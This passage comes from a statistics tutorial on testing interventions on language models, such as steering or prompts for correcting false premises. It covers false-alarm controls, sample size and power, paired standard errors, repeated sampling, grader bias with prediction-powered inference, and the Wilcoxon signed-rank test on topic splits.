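*RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) contains 400 such pairs, built from requests for recommendations. In one pair, the user asks whether to read a book that the catalog lists under The New Press. The clean version names that publisher, and the corrupted version names Harvard University Press. Eleven models answered both versions of every pair, giving 4,400 answers to the clean versions and 4,400 to the corrupted ones.

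| Result | Answers or pairs | Share of 4,400 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged the corrupted request | 2,176 | 49.45% |
| Flagged the clean request | 24 | 0.55% |
| Flagged the corrupted request but not its clean twin | 2,158 | 49.05% |

The last row is the most useful measure because a model that objects to everything would score zero on it. The three counts also show that in 18 of the 24 false alarms, the model flagged both versions of the pair, so its objection to the corrupted version may have had nothing to do with the error.

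These models had received no intervention. A test of an intervention has to include the true claims both before and after it, since the false-alarm rate may be near zero before and much higher after. The test also needs enough true claims. If a model objects to none of ten, its real false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. If it objects to none of 60, the upper limit is about 5%.

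General ability tests do not replace this control. Chen and colleagues found that steering lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 78% to 61% on 233 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. That is a serious side effect, but it doesn't show whether the model had begun to reject true claims.

Lee's benchmark has a similar safeguard, because half of its 80 test tasks have a correct answer in the database. The agent answered 24 of those 40, all correctly, and declined or asked for clarification on the other 16. A test with only unanswerable questions would not have shown this caution.

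### How many items

Power is the probability that a test reaches significance when the effect has a given size, and researchers conventionally aim for 80%. For paired yes/no outcomes, the number of items needed to reach that power depends on the discordant share *d*, which is the share of items whose outcome changes in either direction, and the expected difference δ, which is the share gained minus the share lost.

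In the +1, −1 and 0 scoring used earlier, the square of the score is 1 for every discordant item, so the mean square is *d*. The mean is δ, so the variance is *d* − δ². For 80% power, the true effect has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero, where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the power. Setting δ = 2.80 × √((*d* − δ²)/*n*) and solving for *n* gives

*n* = 7.85 × (*d* − δ²) / δ²

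Kotawala (2026) gives the same formula in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, writing the variance in terms of the two rates and their correlation.

| Discordant share | Items for a 5-point effect | 10-point effect | 18-point effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 620 | 150 | 40 |
| 35% | 1,090 | 270 | 80 |
| 50% | 1,560 | 380 | 110 |

In the invented example, 35% of the items were discordant, so detecting an 18-point effect would take about 80 items and detecting a 10-point effect about 270. With 60 items, the smallest effect the test could detect with 80% power is about 20 points. For a single split of ten items, the formula gives 39 points, which is impossible because the difference cannot exceed the discordant share of 35%.

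These numbers hold for independent items. For a claim about new topics, the researcher multiplies them by the design effect, which is about 1.4 for the paired differences in the example. The 80 items then become roughly 110, in 11 splits of ten.

The discordant share is hard to guess in advance, but researchers can estimate it from a pilot. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026) describes how clinical researchers can count the discordant pairs partway through a trial without looking at which treatment did better, then adjust the sample size while keeping the expected effect fixed. Researchers testing an intervention on a language model can likewise count how many pilot items changed without looking at whether they changed for better or worse.

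*Qistas* did this kind of calculation before settling its design. Its refusal test compares matched prompts, and the protocol raised the number of pairs from 30 to 50 because 30 could have detected only extreme one-sidedness. Even with 50 pairs, if 30% are discordant, only 15 carry any information, and about 85% of those would have to go the same way for 80% power. Detecting a three-to-one imbalance with the same power takes about 30 discordant pairs. An 18-point effect with 35% of items discordant is also roughly a three-to-one imbalance, so it needs about 30 discordant items, or 86 items in total, which is close to the formula's answer.

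Adjusting the output of some standard sample-size calculators for pairing can give about half the number of items a paired test needs. In Kotawala's example, the rates are 65% and 60%, the correlation between paired outcomes is 0.30, and the test requires 1,028 items. Three widely used formulas and programs return a number for each of two separate groups. A user who multiplies that number by one minus the correlation to allow for pairing gets 515.

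Asking each question several times can partly make up for a shortage of items. In an example by Miller with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Repetition reduces only the noise from variation in a model's answers to the same question, so it would not help with a model that always gives the same answer.

### Why significant results from small tests overstate the effect

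With 60 items, 35% of them discordant, an observed difference needs to be about 15 points to reach significance. If the true effect is 10 points, a result will be significant only when chance pushes the estimate well above the true effect. The table gives the figures under the normal approximation.

| True effect | Power with 60 items | Average significant estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 points | 66% | 22 points |
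| 10 points | 25% | 20 points |
| 5 points | 10% | 19 points |

The average significant estimate hardly depends on the true effect, so the 18 points in the invented example could easily have come from a true effect of half that size. If the true effect were 5 points, about 4% of the significant results would have the wrong sign. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a more extreme simulation by Gelman and Carlin, in which a study had 6% power. The significant results exaggerated the true effect by a factor of 9.7 on average, and 24% of them had the wrong sign.

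The exaggeration comes from selecting on significance, which happens when only significant results get published or when a researcher tries ten prompts and writes up the one that worked. A researcher who reports every result gives estimates that are individually noisy but right on average.

A researcher who takes the 18 points at face value would plan the next study with about 80 items. If the true effect is 10 points, that study has only about a one in three chance of reaching significance, and a nonsignificant result would seem to contradict the first. It is safer to plan for the smallest effect that would matter in practice.

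## Running and grading the two conditions

Writing new items is slow, but researchers can also get a more precise result from the items they already have by comparing the conditions item by item and asking the model each question several times. Neither these steps nor a larger test protects against a grader that makes different mistakes in the two conditions.

### Comparing each item with itself

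Let *a* be the distance of an item's score after the intervention from the average score after it, and let *b* be the same distance before the intervention. The item's paired difference then lies *a* − *b* from the average difference, and

(*a* − *b*)² = *a*² + *b*² − 2*ab*

Averaged over all items, the terms on the right become Var(*A*), Var(*B*) and 2 Cov(*A*, *B*), which gives the identity from the first section.

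The identity also reproduces the two standard errors given there for the invented example, using the number of items the model corrected both times. The model corrected 21 items before the intervention and lost 5 of them, so that number is 16.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Var(*A*), after | 0.533 × 0.467 | 0.249 |
| Var(*B*), before | 0.350 × 0.650 | 0.228 |
| Cov(*A*, *B*) | 16/60 − 0.533 × 0.350 | 0.080 |
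| Unpaired standard error | √((0.249 + 0.228)/60) | 8.9 points |
| Paired standard error | √((0.249 + 0.228 − 0.160)/60) | 7.3 points |

Pairing removes about a third of the variance here. A researcher who used different items in the two conditions would need about 90 in each to get the same precision. When the two variances are similar, the share removed is roughly the correlation between outcomes before and after the intervention, which is 0.34 in the example. Pairing therefore helps much more when the intervention leaves most answers unchanged than when it reshuffles them.

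The calculation requires item-level results, which many papers don't publish. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* compares many pairs of models and finds that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of a single model's rate, which can serve as a rule of thumb when item-level results are missing. In the example, it would give about 6.3 points instead of 7.3, which is close enough for a rough check of someone else's table.

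### Averaging repeated answers

A language model normally picks each word at random according to its probabilities, so it may correct a false claim on one run and accept it on the next. Let *p* be the model's chance of correcting a given item before the intervention and *q* its chance after. The variance of the paired difference then has two parts:

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*q* − *p*) + average of [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)]

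The between-item part, Var(*q* − *p*), exists because the intervention helps more on some items than on others. The within-item part comes from the randomness of the answers. If the model answers each item *K* times in each condition and the researcher averages the scores, the within-item part is divided by *K* and the between-item part stays the same:

SE = √((*V*between + *V*within/*K*)/*n*)

In the invented example, the two parts add up to 0.316, but with only one answer per item we can't tell how large each part is. The table gives the standard error of the 18-point effect, in percentage points, under four assumptions.

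| Within-item share of the variance | *K* = 1 | *K* = 5 | *K* = 20 | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7.3 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| One third | 7.3 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Two thirds | 7.3 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| 90% | 7.3 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 2.3 |

Five answers per item usually bring most of the gain in precision. Going from 5 to 20 means generating and grading 1,800 more answers, and when two thirds of the variance is within items, it lowers the standard error by only 0.6 points.

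The item is still the unit of analysis after averaging. Miller warns against pooling all the answers as if they were independent. With 20 answers per item and two thirds of the variance within items, pooling would give a standard error of 1.6 points instead of the correct 4.4. Averaging also doesn't reduce the variation between topics. For a claim about new topics, with an intraclass correlation of 0.05 between single-answer differences, 20 answers per item would lower the standard error only from 8.7 points to 6.6.

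#### How much of the noise comes from the answers

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* calls the between-item part data noise and the within-item part prediction noise, and measures both for a large number of model pairs. At temperatures from 0.7 to 1 (temperature controls how random the model's word choices are), prediction noise was usually larger. On MATH500, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise, so more than 80% of the variance was within items. For two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and were tested on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from data noise was about a sixth of that from prediction noise, so about 97% of the variance was within items.

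The paper also works out what this means for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for two typical models with about 50% accuracy.

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for *p* < 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Combining pairing with averaging works so well because pairing removes most of the noise from item difficulty, and most of the remaining noise is randomness that averaging can reduce. A prompt or steering vector applied to a single model should be a favorable case, at least if its effect is similar across items. But all of these measurements come from tests of correct answers, so the proportions may differ for refusals or corrections.

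A pilot with about five answers per item can be used to estimate the variance within and between items. The within-item variance comes from the differences among answers to the same item. To estimate the between-item variance, the researcher calculates the variance of the item averages and subtracts the noise left in them. Without this subtraction, estimates of data noise on MATH500 had a relative error of about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

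Averaging over many repeated answers can make a trivial effect statistically significant. In the paper's example, two models answer each of 100 true/false questions correctly with probabilities of 60% and 61%. Enough repeated answers would make this difference significant, but a user who took a majority vote over many answers would get a perfect score from either model.

### Answers that change without an intervention

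Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how consistently four small models refuse harmful requests. Each model answered each of 876 prompts 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and a grader labeled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts received more than one label. For Llama 3.1 8B, labels differed across the five seeds on 9.5% of prompts at temperature 0 and 19.6% at temperature 1.

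Most prompts got the same label all 20 times. The rest were borderline requests, and many of those with the least consistent labels were about copyright, such as requests for song lyrics. The label of a single answer matched the majority label of all 20 answers 92.4% of the time, and the majority label of three answers matched it 95% of the time.

This instability creates discordant items even when the intervention does nothing. Rath (2026), in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, studied it in small models that chose between two people and an "unknown" option on questions that gave no basis for choosing a person. Rath wanted to know how often further training made a model replace "unknown" with a stereotyped answer. To measure the noise, Rath ran each model without the further training under different seeds, at a temperature of only 0.3, and compared its answers. Fewer than 1% of refusals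 turned into stereotyped answers in two models that refused reliably, compared with 27% in OLMo-2-1B.

Rath calls this rate the churn floor and reports how far each loss of refusals exceeds it. A researcher testing a prompt or steering vector can get a similar figure by running the unmodified model twice. In the invented example, the model lost five corrections with the intervention. If two baseline runs also differed by about five losses and five gains, there would be no reason to think the intervention had broken those five items. The net gain of 11 would still be a fair estimate of the effect, because random losses and gains cancel out on average.

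### Stable seeds and temperature zero

Chen and colleagues ran six methods on two models with five seeds each, and the standard deviation over seeds was at most 4.2 points. They correctly conclude that their correction rates are not artifacts of a particular seed. But every seed used the same 134 items, so the standard deviation doesn't measure how much the rates would vary on other false claims.

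A standard deviation of 4.2 points between seeds isn't especially small either. That method averaged 31.5% on 134 items, for which the binomial formula gives a total standard error of 4.0 points. Independent random answers can't truly vary by more than this between seeds, so the excess is presumably due to chance, as there were only five runs. (A standard deviation from five runs has a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.) Over all twelve combinations of method and model, the variance between seeds averages about 85% of the binomial total. This suggests that the model's inconsistency was the main source of noise on these items, which makes sense if many were borderline. Averaging the five answers to each item would then have given noticeably tighter intervals than the published ones, which are about 17 points wide and use one greedy answer per item.

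Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the variation between runs, but the uncertainty about new items remains. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, which gives a between-item variance of 1/12 and a total variance of 1/4. If the questions are true/false, at temperature 0 the model always answers correctly on items where its chance was above one half and always answers incorrectly where it was below. This eliminates the within-item variance but raises the between-item variance to 1/4.

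The two settings are equally precise with one answer per question, but with many answers the variance at temperature 1 can fall to 1/12, while at temperature 0 it stays at 1/4. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* reports a similar pattern in real data. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, the total noise was similar at temperatures 0.8 and 0.2, but it was mostly prediction noise at 0.8 and mostly data noise at 0.2.

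Temperature can also change average accuracy. If the chances of success in Miller's example ranged from one third to 1, average accuracy would be 67% at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature 0. It is therefore better to test an intervention at the temperature people will use. When the whole answer is a single token, such as the letter in a multiple-choice test, researchers can avoid sampling noise by reading the model's probability for that token. This doesn't work for corrections written in free text.

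### When the grader makes mistakes

Suppose that a grader recognizes a real correction with probability *Se*, its sensitivity, and recognizes the absence of a correction with probability *Sp*, its specificity. If the true correction rate is *p*, the grader reports

measured rate = *p* × *Se* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *Sp*)

If *Se* and *Sp* are the same in both conditions, subtracting the measured rate before the intervention from the measured rate after it leaves

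measured effect = true effect × (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%, the measured effect is 0.85 times the true effect, so a true effect of 18.3 points would appear as 15.6. Error rates that are equal in both conditions make an effect look smaller, but a true effect of zero still gives a measured effect of zero.

A grader whose error rate differs between conditions can create an apparent effect. Suppose a new prompt makes the model hedge more without correcting any more false claims, so the true correction rate is 35% in both conditions. The grader sometimes mistakes hedging for correction, so its false-positive rate rises from 5% to 20%, and the measured correction rate rises by 0.65 × 15, or about 10 points. This difference would often not be statistically significant with 60 items, but it almost always would be with 600, because the standard error would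 be only a little over 2 points and the bias would still be about 10.

This worry is realistic because interventions often change the style of answers. On LLaMA3.1-8B, steering by Chen and colleagues raised a measure of repeated phrases from 0.037 to 0.077. They checked their grader against two human annotators on 200 answers and found 93.5% agreement on whether the model had corrected the claim. If the grader's false positive and false negative rates were equal, the shrinkage factor would be 0.87. Those answers came from the study's main experiment, apparently without steering, so they may not show how the grader handles steered text. The similar rates from their second grader are reassuring unless both graders have the same bias.

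Their grader's task was also easier than most, because its instructions described what was false in each premise. It only had to check whether the answer dealt with that error. Anyone who writes false-premise items knows the error in advance and can include it in the grader's instructions.

Changing the grader can change the results as much as many interventions do. Larsen had two language models label the same 35,040 answers, and they agreed on 89% of them. Llama 3.1 70B labeled 87% of the answers as refusals, while Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled 80%. The same grader should therefore grade both conditions with the same instructions. It should also not be told which condition an answer came from.

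A simple, common rule for reading multiple-choice answers falls back on the first A, B or C anywhere in the output. Rath found that this rule would have affected up to 91% of parsed answers for one model whose output format had drifted, nearly always by recording an A. Because training had caused the drift, most of the errors would have fallen in one condition.

### False positives despite high agreement

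Researchers often report that a grader agrees well with people and then run their statistical tests on its labels. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated this practice with graders that favored one of two equally good conditions. A test at the 5% level should find a difference 5% of the time when none exists. For yes/no labels, a grader with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 still gave false positives about 37% of the time. (Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce and is 1 when agreement is perfect.)

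For ratings from 1 to 5, the risk of a false positive was highest at agreement scores of 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect", and returned to normal only above 0.99. This is probably because an erratic grader adds enough noise to keep a small bias from reaching significance, while a consistent grader adds too little to do so. The exact percentages depend on the biases that Arawjo built into the simulations. In control runs without bias, the false-positive rate stayed at about 5%.

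Arawjo also gives an example with real data. Trained raters had scored 860 student essays on four topics, and their average scores were almost equal across topics (*p* = 0.47 for a difference). Six language models graded the same essays, and on a random sample their average score agreed with the raters' scores with a kappa of 0.66. But a test on the models' scores found a difference between topics (*p* = 0.0002), mainly because the models overrated essays on one topic and underrated those on another.

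### Correcting the grader with human labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines a language model's labels for all items with human labels for some of them. For a paired test, it needs

- the grader's labels for every item in both conditions, and
- human labels in both conditions for a random subset of the items.

The human labels show how far off the grader's estimate is on the subset, and PPI applies that correction to the rest:

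estimate = *H* + λ × (*J*rest − *J*subset)

*H* is the paired difference on the subset based on human labels, *J*subset is the paired difference on the same items based on the grader's labels, and *J*rest is the grader's paired difference on all the other items. The weight λ is between 0 and 1 and depends on how well the grader tracks the human labels.

For example, suppose a test has 300 items and people label 50 of them. On those 50, the improvement is 12 points by the human labels and 20 by the grader's scores. On the other 250, it is 18 by the grader's scores. With λ = 1 the estimate is 12 + (18 − 20) = 10 points, which is the grader's 18 minus its apparent bias of 8. With λ = 0 the estimate is 12, from the human labels alone. At any fixed λ the estimate is right on average, because the grader's bias affects *J*rest and *J*subset equally and cancels.

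The 8-point bias estimate comes from only 50 items, so it is uncertain. PPI includes this uncertainty in the standard error. Subtracting the 8 points and then treating all 300 items as human-graded would wrongly leave it out.

Arawjo demonstrates the effect on a simulated test of a writing prompt. The new prompt improved the text by 1.5 points on a 25-point scale but also made it shorter, and the grader gave longer text higher scores. The raw scores therefore showed almost no difference (−0.08 points). With human labels for 15 of the 60 items in each condition, PPI estimated the improvement at 1.43 points, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

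#### What the grader's labels are worth

PPI makes the human labels go further. If people label *n* of *N* items, the labels are worth about

*n* / (1 − *r*²(1 − *n*/*N*))

where *r* is the correlation between the grader's scores and the human scores. With 50 labels on 300 items, an *r*² of 0.2 makes them worth 60 labels, 0.4 makes them worth 75 and 0.6 makes them worth 100.

A paired test uses the difference between the two grades for each question, which is harder to get right than a single grade because the grader can err in either condition. In the invented example, if a grader were right 93.5% of the time, with independent errors, the *r*² between its grades and the true values would be about 0.76 for single answers but 0.66 for the paired differences.

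Arawjo recommends an *r*² of at least 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6, and considers a grader with an *r*² below 0.2 not worth using. People should label at least 30 items in each condition. Arawjo's software, evalstats, does not report PPI results with fewer than 15, and its main comparison function also requires at least 50 items in total.

The human labels have to come from a random sample. If people label only the answers that look doubtful, the grader's errors on those answers won't represent its errors on the rest. Researchers also shouldn't adjust the grader's instructions after seeing the labeled items, since the grader would then look more accurate on them than it is elsewhere. Perfect agreement between the grader and the human labels on a small sample can also mislead, because PPI would treat the grader as infallible. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary items per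 condition, with one grading error in each direction.

PPI would help little on a test as small as the invented example. If people labeled 30 of the 60 items and *r*² were 0.4, PPI would give only about as much precision as 38 labels. Grading all 120 answers by hand would be better and might take an afternoon. PPI makes more sense for a test with several hundred items or many repeated answers. Evalstats can't yet combine PPI with repeated runs, so a researcher who wants both would have to program the correction.

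#### The Wilcoxon version

PPI was designed for averages, where each item contributes separately. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the paired differences by size, so each item's rank depends on all the others, and ranks in a labeled subset are not comparable with those in the full test.

Arawjo avoids this by using an equivalent form of the test, which averages every pair of differences, including each difference paired with itself, and counts the positive averages. This count equals the sum of the ranks of the gains, provided there are no ties or zeros. For example, differences of +4, +1 and −2 give the averages 4, 1, −2, 2.5, 1 and −0.5, four of which are positive. In the usual calculation, the gains +1 and +4 have ranks 1 and 3, which also add up to 4.

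The share of positive averages means the same thing in a subset as in the full test, so PPI can correct it as it would a mean. In simulations with biased graders and no true effect, the corrected Wilcoxon test gave false positives 4.4% of the time on average, compared with 15.6% for the ordinary test on raw scores. It detected a modest real effect 33% of the time, compared with 14.5% for a test on the human-labeled items alone.

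Arawjo validated the corrected Wilcoxon test on numerical ratings but not on yes/no outcomes, which produce many ties. For yes/no outcomes, evalstats uses a corrected paired t-test. The corrected Wilcoxon test also assumes that items are independent and needs at least 15 human-labeled units, so it can't be run on six split results. A researcher who wants a Wilcoxon test on six splits of ten items each should have people grade every answer first.

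## The Wilcoxon signed-rank test on paired split results

The invented example has six paired differences, one per topic: +4, +1, +3, 0, +4 and −1 items. These six numbers are the data for a claim about topics in general. Researchers often test such a short list with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks of the gains with those of the losses.

### The procedure

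Frank Wilcoxon published the test in 1945 in *Individual Comparisons by Ranking Methods*. For split results it works like this:

1. For each split, subtract the result before the intervention from the result after it.
2. Drop any difference of zero.
3. Rank the remaining differences by size, ignoring their signs and giving the smallest a rank of 1. Tied differences share the average of the ranks they occupy.
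4. Add up the ranks of the gains and, separately, the ranks of the losses.
5. Go through every possible pattern of plus and minus signs, and count the patterns that are at least as lopsided as the observed one.

| Split | Difference | Rank among gains | Rank among losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +4 | 4.5 | |
| 2 | +1 | 1.5 | |
| 3 | +3 | 3 | |
| 4 | 0 | dropped | dropped |
| 5 | +4 | 4.5 | |
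| 6 | −1 | | 1.5 |
| Sum | | 13.5 | 1.5 |

If the intervention does nothing, the "before" and "after" results are interchangeable, so a difference of +4 could just as easily have been −4. Five nonzero differences have 2⁵ = 32 sign patterns, all equally likely. The ranks of the losses add up to 1.5 or less in three of them: no losses, a loss only on split 2, and a loss only on split 6. Another three patterns are equally lopsided toward losses, so the two-sided p-value is 6/32, or about 0.19.

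Listing the patterns by hand soon becomes impractical, since 15 splits have 32,768 of them. Without ties, there is a shortcut. Let *u*ₙ(*w*) be the number of patterns of *n* ranks in which the losses add up to *w*. The largest rank, *n*, is either a gain or a loss, so

*u*ₙ(*w*) = *u*ₙ₋₁(*w*) + *u*ₙ₋₁(*w* − *n*)

Software can build up the exact distribution this way one rank at a time.

The documentation of SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, uses an example from Wilcoxon's paper with the heights of 15 pairs of corn plants. The cross-fertilized plant was taller than the self-fertilized one in 13 pairs. When the height differences are ranked from smallest to largest, ignoring sign, the two losses have ranks 10 and 14. These ranks add up to 24, which gives an exact p-value of 0.041. A sign test, which counts wins and ignores their size, would give 0.007. The Wilcoxon p-value is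 higher because the two losses were among the largest differences.

### Zeros and ties

Dropping the zeros can make the evidence for a gain look stronger when every result gets worse. The statistician John Pratt gave an example in 1959 with 13 values: one zero, eleven gains and one loss larger than any gain. After dropping the zero, the one-sided p-value for a gain is 0.017. If every value were slightly lower, the zero would become a small loss, and the p-value would fall to 0.013.

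Pratt proposed including the zeros in the ranking but leaving their ranks out of the sums. In the invented example, the zero takes rank 1 and raises the other ranks by one, so the gains add up to 17.5 and the losses to 2.5. Three of the 32 patterns still have losses that small, so the p-value is still 0.19. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) recommends a third method, which divides the ranks of the zeros equally between gains and losses. If the number of zeros is odd, this method drops one, which in this example gives Wilcoxon's original calculation.

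Scores on splits of ten items differ by whole items, so many of the paired differences are tied or zero. Ties change the exact distribution of the test statistic, which makes printed tables of critical values only approximate. With a handful of splits, one can still find the exact distribution by counting the sign patterns using the averaged ranks, as above.

Rounding errors in software can also break ties that should exist. In one of SciPy's examples, three differences should all have a size of 0.05, but the computer stores them with discrepancies around the seventeenth decimal place and ranks them separately. The p-value is then 0.56 instead of 0.50. Entering differences as numbers of items, such as 4 instead of 0.6 − 0.2, avoids this when the splits are the same size. In R, a programming language for statistics, the Wilcoxon function now by default compares only the first seven significant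 digits when it looks for ties (R Project, 2026).

### When software switches to an approximation

For large samples, the rank sum is approximately normal, so software can use a normal approximation instead of counting sign patterns. SciPy calculates exact p-values for up to 50 pairs if there are no ties or zeros. Otherwise, it goes through all the sign patterns for up to 13 pairs and uses the normal approximation for larger samples. According to the R Project's *Wilcoxon Rank Sum and Signed Rank Tests*, R calculates exact p-values for fewer than 50 values, with or without ties.

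The R Project (2025) announced exact p-values for tied data only in September 2025, and earlier versions of R used the approximation with a warning. R's exact test also uses Pratt's treatment of zeros from version 4.6.0, which *What's New in R 4.6.0?* (Hyde, 2026) lists for release on April 24, 2026. The approximate test does so from version 4.7.0. The same data can therefore give different p-values in different versions of R, so the version and method are worth reporting.

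For a handful of splits, the approximation usually gives p-values that are too small. CRAN's *Package Check Results*, a log of automatic tests on R packages, contains a case where the exact p-value is 0.0625 and the older approximation gave 0.059. That version includes a continuity correction, which moves the rank sum half a unit toward its expected value. SciPy's approximation omits this correction by default, so for five gains and no losses it would give 0.043, which looks significant although the exact value is 0.0625. The current version of SciPy would give this result only if the user requested the approximation. According to *Errors in wilcox family functions*, a message on the R developers' mailing list, R-devel, the approximation is worst in the tails of the distribution, where small p-values come from.

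### A sign-flip test and a t-test

A sign-flip test goes through the same patterns of plus and minus signs but adds up the differences themselves instead of their ranks. In the example, the differences add up to +11 items, and the largest possible total is 13. Only the same three patterns as before reach 11 or more, so the two-sided p-value is again 6/32.

A paired t-test divides the mean difference by its standard error. The mean is 1.83 items per split and the standard deviation is 2.14, so the standard error is 2.14/√6 = 0.87 and *t* = 1.83/0.87 = 2.10. With five degrees of freedom, the p-value is about 0.09. In percentage points the standard error is 8.7, which matches the earlier figure for six splits of ten items at an intraclass correlation of 0.05. Both calculations allow the effect to differ between topics.

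| Test on the six splits | Two-sided p-value |
| --- | --- |
| Wilcoxon, exact | 0.19 |
| Wilcoxon, normal approximation | 0.10 |
| Wilcoxon, normal approximation with continuity correction | 0.13 |
| Sign-flip test on the mean, exact | 0.19 |
| Paired t-test | 0.09 |

None of these p-values is significant, but they vary by a factor of two on the same six numbers. The researcher should choose the test before seeing the results, to avoid picking the most convenient one.

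The t-test can give smaller p-values because it assumes that the differences come from a normal distribution, and six values are too few to check this. This is one of Demšar's three arguments for preferring the Wilcoxon test when comparing two machine-learning methods across data sets. The others are that one extreme data set can distort a t-test, and that a five-point gain may not mean the same on an easy data set as on a hard one. The Wilcoxon test only assumes that larger differences should count for more. In Demšar's worked example with 14 data sets, the losses had a rank sum of 12, below the critical value of 21, so the difference was significant.

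Demšar's paper is still a standard reference. For example, *Don't Pay Attention, PLANT It* (Saha Roy, Wallace and Aslam, 2024) cites it for the test behind the significance marks in its tables. García and Herrera (2008) criticized it for covering some advanced topics too thinly, especially comparing many methods at once, but agreed that it introduced the basic procedures correctly.

Demšar's arguments against the t-test are weaker for topic splits than for the data sets he considered. The splits contain the same kind of item with the same grading, so a gain of two items means roughly the same on each, and Demšar allows averaging over related problems like these. Each difference is also a sum over ten items, so its distribution is closer to normal. A t-test on six topic splits is defensible if the researcher planned it in advance, though its p-value is less certain than one from an exact test.

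### The smallest possible p-value

The most favorable result for an intervention is a gain on every split. Only two of the 2ⁿ possible sign patterns, all gains and all losses, are that extreme, so a two-sided Wilcoxon test on *n* nonzero differences can't give a p-value below 2/2ⁿ. The last column of the table shows the largest rank sum of the losses that gives *p* ≤ 0.05, assuming no ties.

| Nonzero differences | Smallest two-sided p-value | Largest rank sum of losses at *p* ≤ 0.05 |
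| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.0625 | never significant |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.016 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 3 |
| 9 | 0.004 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 8 |
| 12 | 0.0005 | 13 |

With six splits, the test is significant only if all six differences have the same sign. A zero rules out significance just as a loss does, because it leaves five nonzero differences, too few for the p-value to reach 0.05. In the invented example, the zero on split 4 therefore ruled out a significant result, whatever happened on the other splits. Pratt's method doesn't help, since five nonzero differences still have only 32 possible sign patterns.

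Such a test has very little power. Suppose the true effect is 18 points and the split differences have a standard deviation of 21 points, as in the example. A split of ten items then shows a gain about 73% of the time, and all six splits show one about 16% of the time. Under the same assumptions, the t-test would reach significance about 40% of the time. If the 60 items were spread over twelve topics, the Wilcoxon test could reach significance even with a few losses.

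A one-sided test halves the smallest possible p-value, so five gains out of five would give 0.031. This is legitimate only if the researcher chose the direction beforehand and would treat even a large loss as "no improvement". Few researchers testing a safety intervention would want to treat a large loss that way.

Demšar writes that there can be as few as five data sets. The paper's table for the two-tailed sign test lists five wins out of five as significant at the 5% level, although the exact p-value is 0.0625.

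#### Five folds and 17 comparisons

Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran into this minimum in *Long Live Fine-Tuning*. They compared nine models on 900 Reddit comments about three false claims. The models labelled each comment as expressing belief in the claim, correcting it or doing neither. The team divided the comments into five folds (equal parts, each used once as the test set) and, for each of 17 comparisons, ran a Wilcoxon test on the five pairs of scores.

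In nine of the 17 comparisons, the difference had the same sign in all five folds. In one of these, RoBERTa, a small model that the researchers had fine-tuned, scored 0.123 higher than Claude Haiku 4.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The p-value was 0.0625, the smallest possible with five folds. The researchers applied Holm's correction for multiple comparisons, which multiplies the smallest of 17 p-values by 17. Since 17 × 0.0625 is more than 1, they reported every corrected p-value as 1.000.

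Lee and colleagues explain in their appendix that no comparison could have been significant, however large the effect. They also ran a permutation test on all 900 comments, randomly swapping the two models' labels on each comment. Seven of the 17 differences were significant after the same correction, including RoBERTa's overall lead.

In a family of 17 comparisons, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/17, or 0.0029, for any result to be significant. The smallest possible p-value is 0.0039 with nine splits and 0.00195 with ten. The family therefore needs at least ten splits, and with ten, at least one comparison must go the same way on every split.

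Lee and colleagues could have used ten smaller folds, because their folds were random parts of one collection. A researcher with five topics can't get ten folds by halving each topic, because the two halves would not be independent.

### Symmetry, floors and ceilings

The Wilcoxon test assumes that the paired differences are independent and, under the null hypothesis, symmetric around zero. If the intervention does nothing and the researcher did not choose the items by their results, the differences are symmetric because swapping "before" and "after" does not change their distribution. This holds even if some topics are much harder than others.

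Keeping only items that the model failed before the intervention breaks the symmetry around zero that the test assumes under the null hypothesis. Regression to the mean could then produce a gain on every split, and the result would be significant even if the intervention had no effect.

Floors and ceilings also matter when the intervention's effect differs between topics. A split that starts at 90% can rise by at most 10 points but can fall by 90. The differences can therefore be skewed, with many small gains and a few large losses that cancel out on average. A significant Wilcoxon result rejects symmetry around zero, which does not by itself show that the average rose when the differences are skewed.

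Unequal split sizes reduce the test's power because the noisiest results tend to get the highest ranks. With the variation in the invented example, the paired difference in rates has a standard error of about 25 points on a split of five items and 9 points on a split of 40, so the largest differences tend to come from the smallest splits. Unequal sizes don't produce false positives if the intervention does nothing. Using differences in item counts instead of rates gives large splits more influence, but the test then measures an effect weighted by the number of items rather than the effect on a typical topic. The researcher should choose between the two in advance.

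#### A significant gain with a lower average

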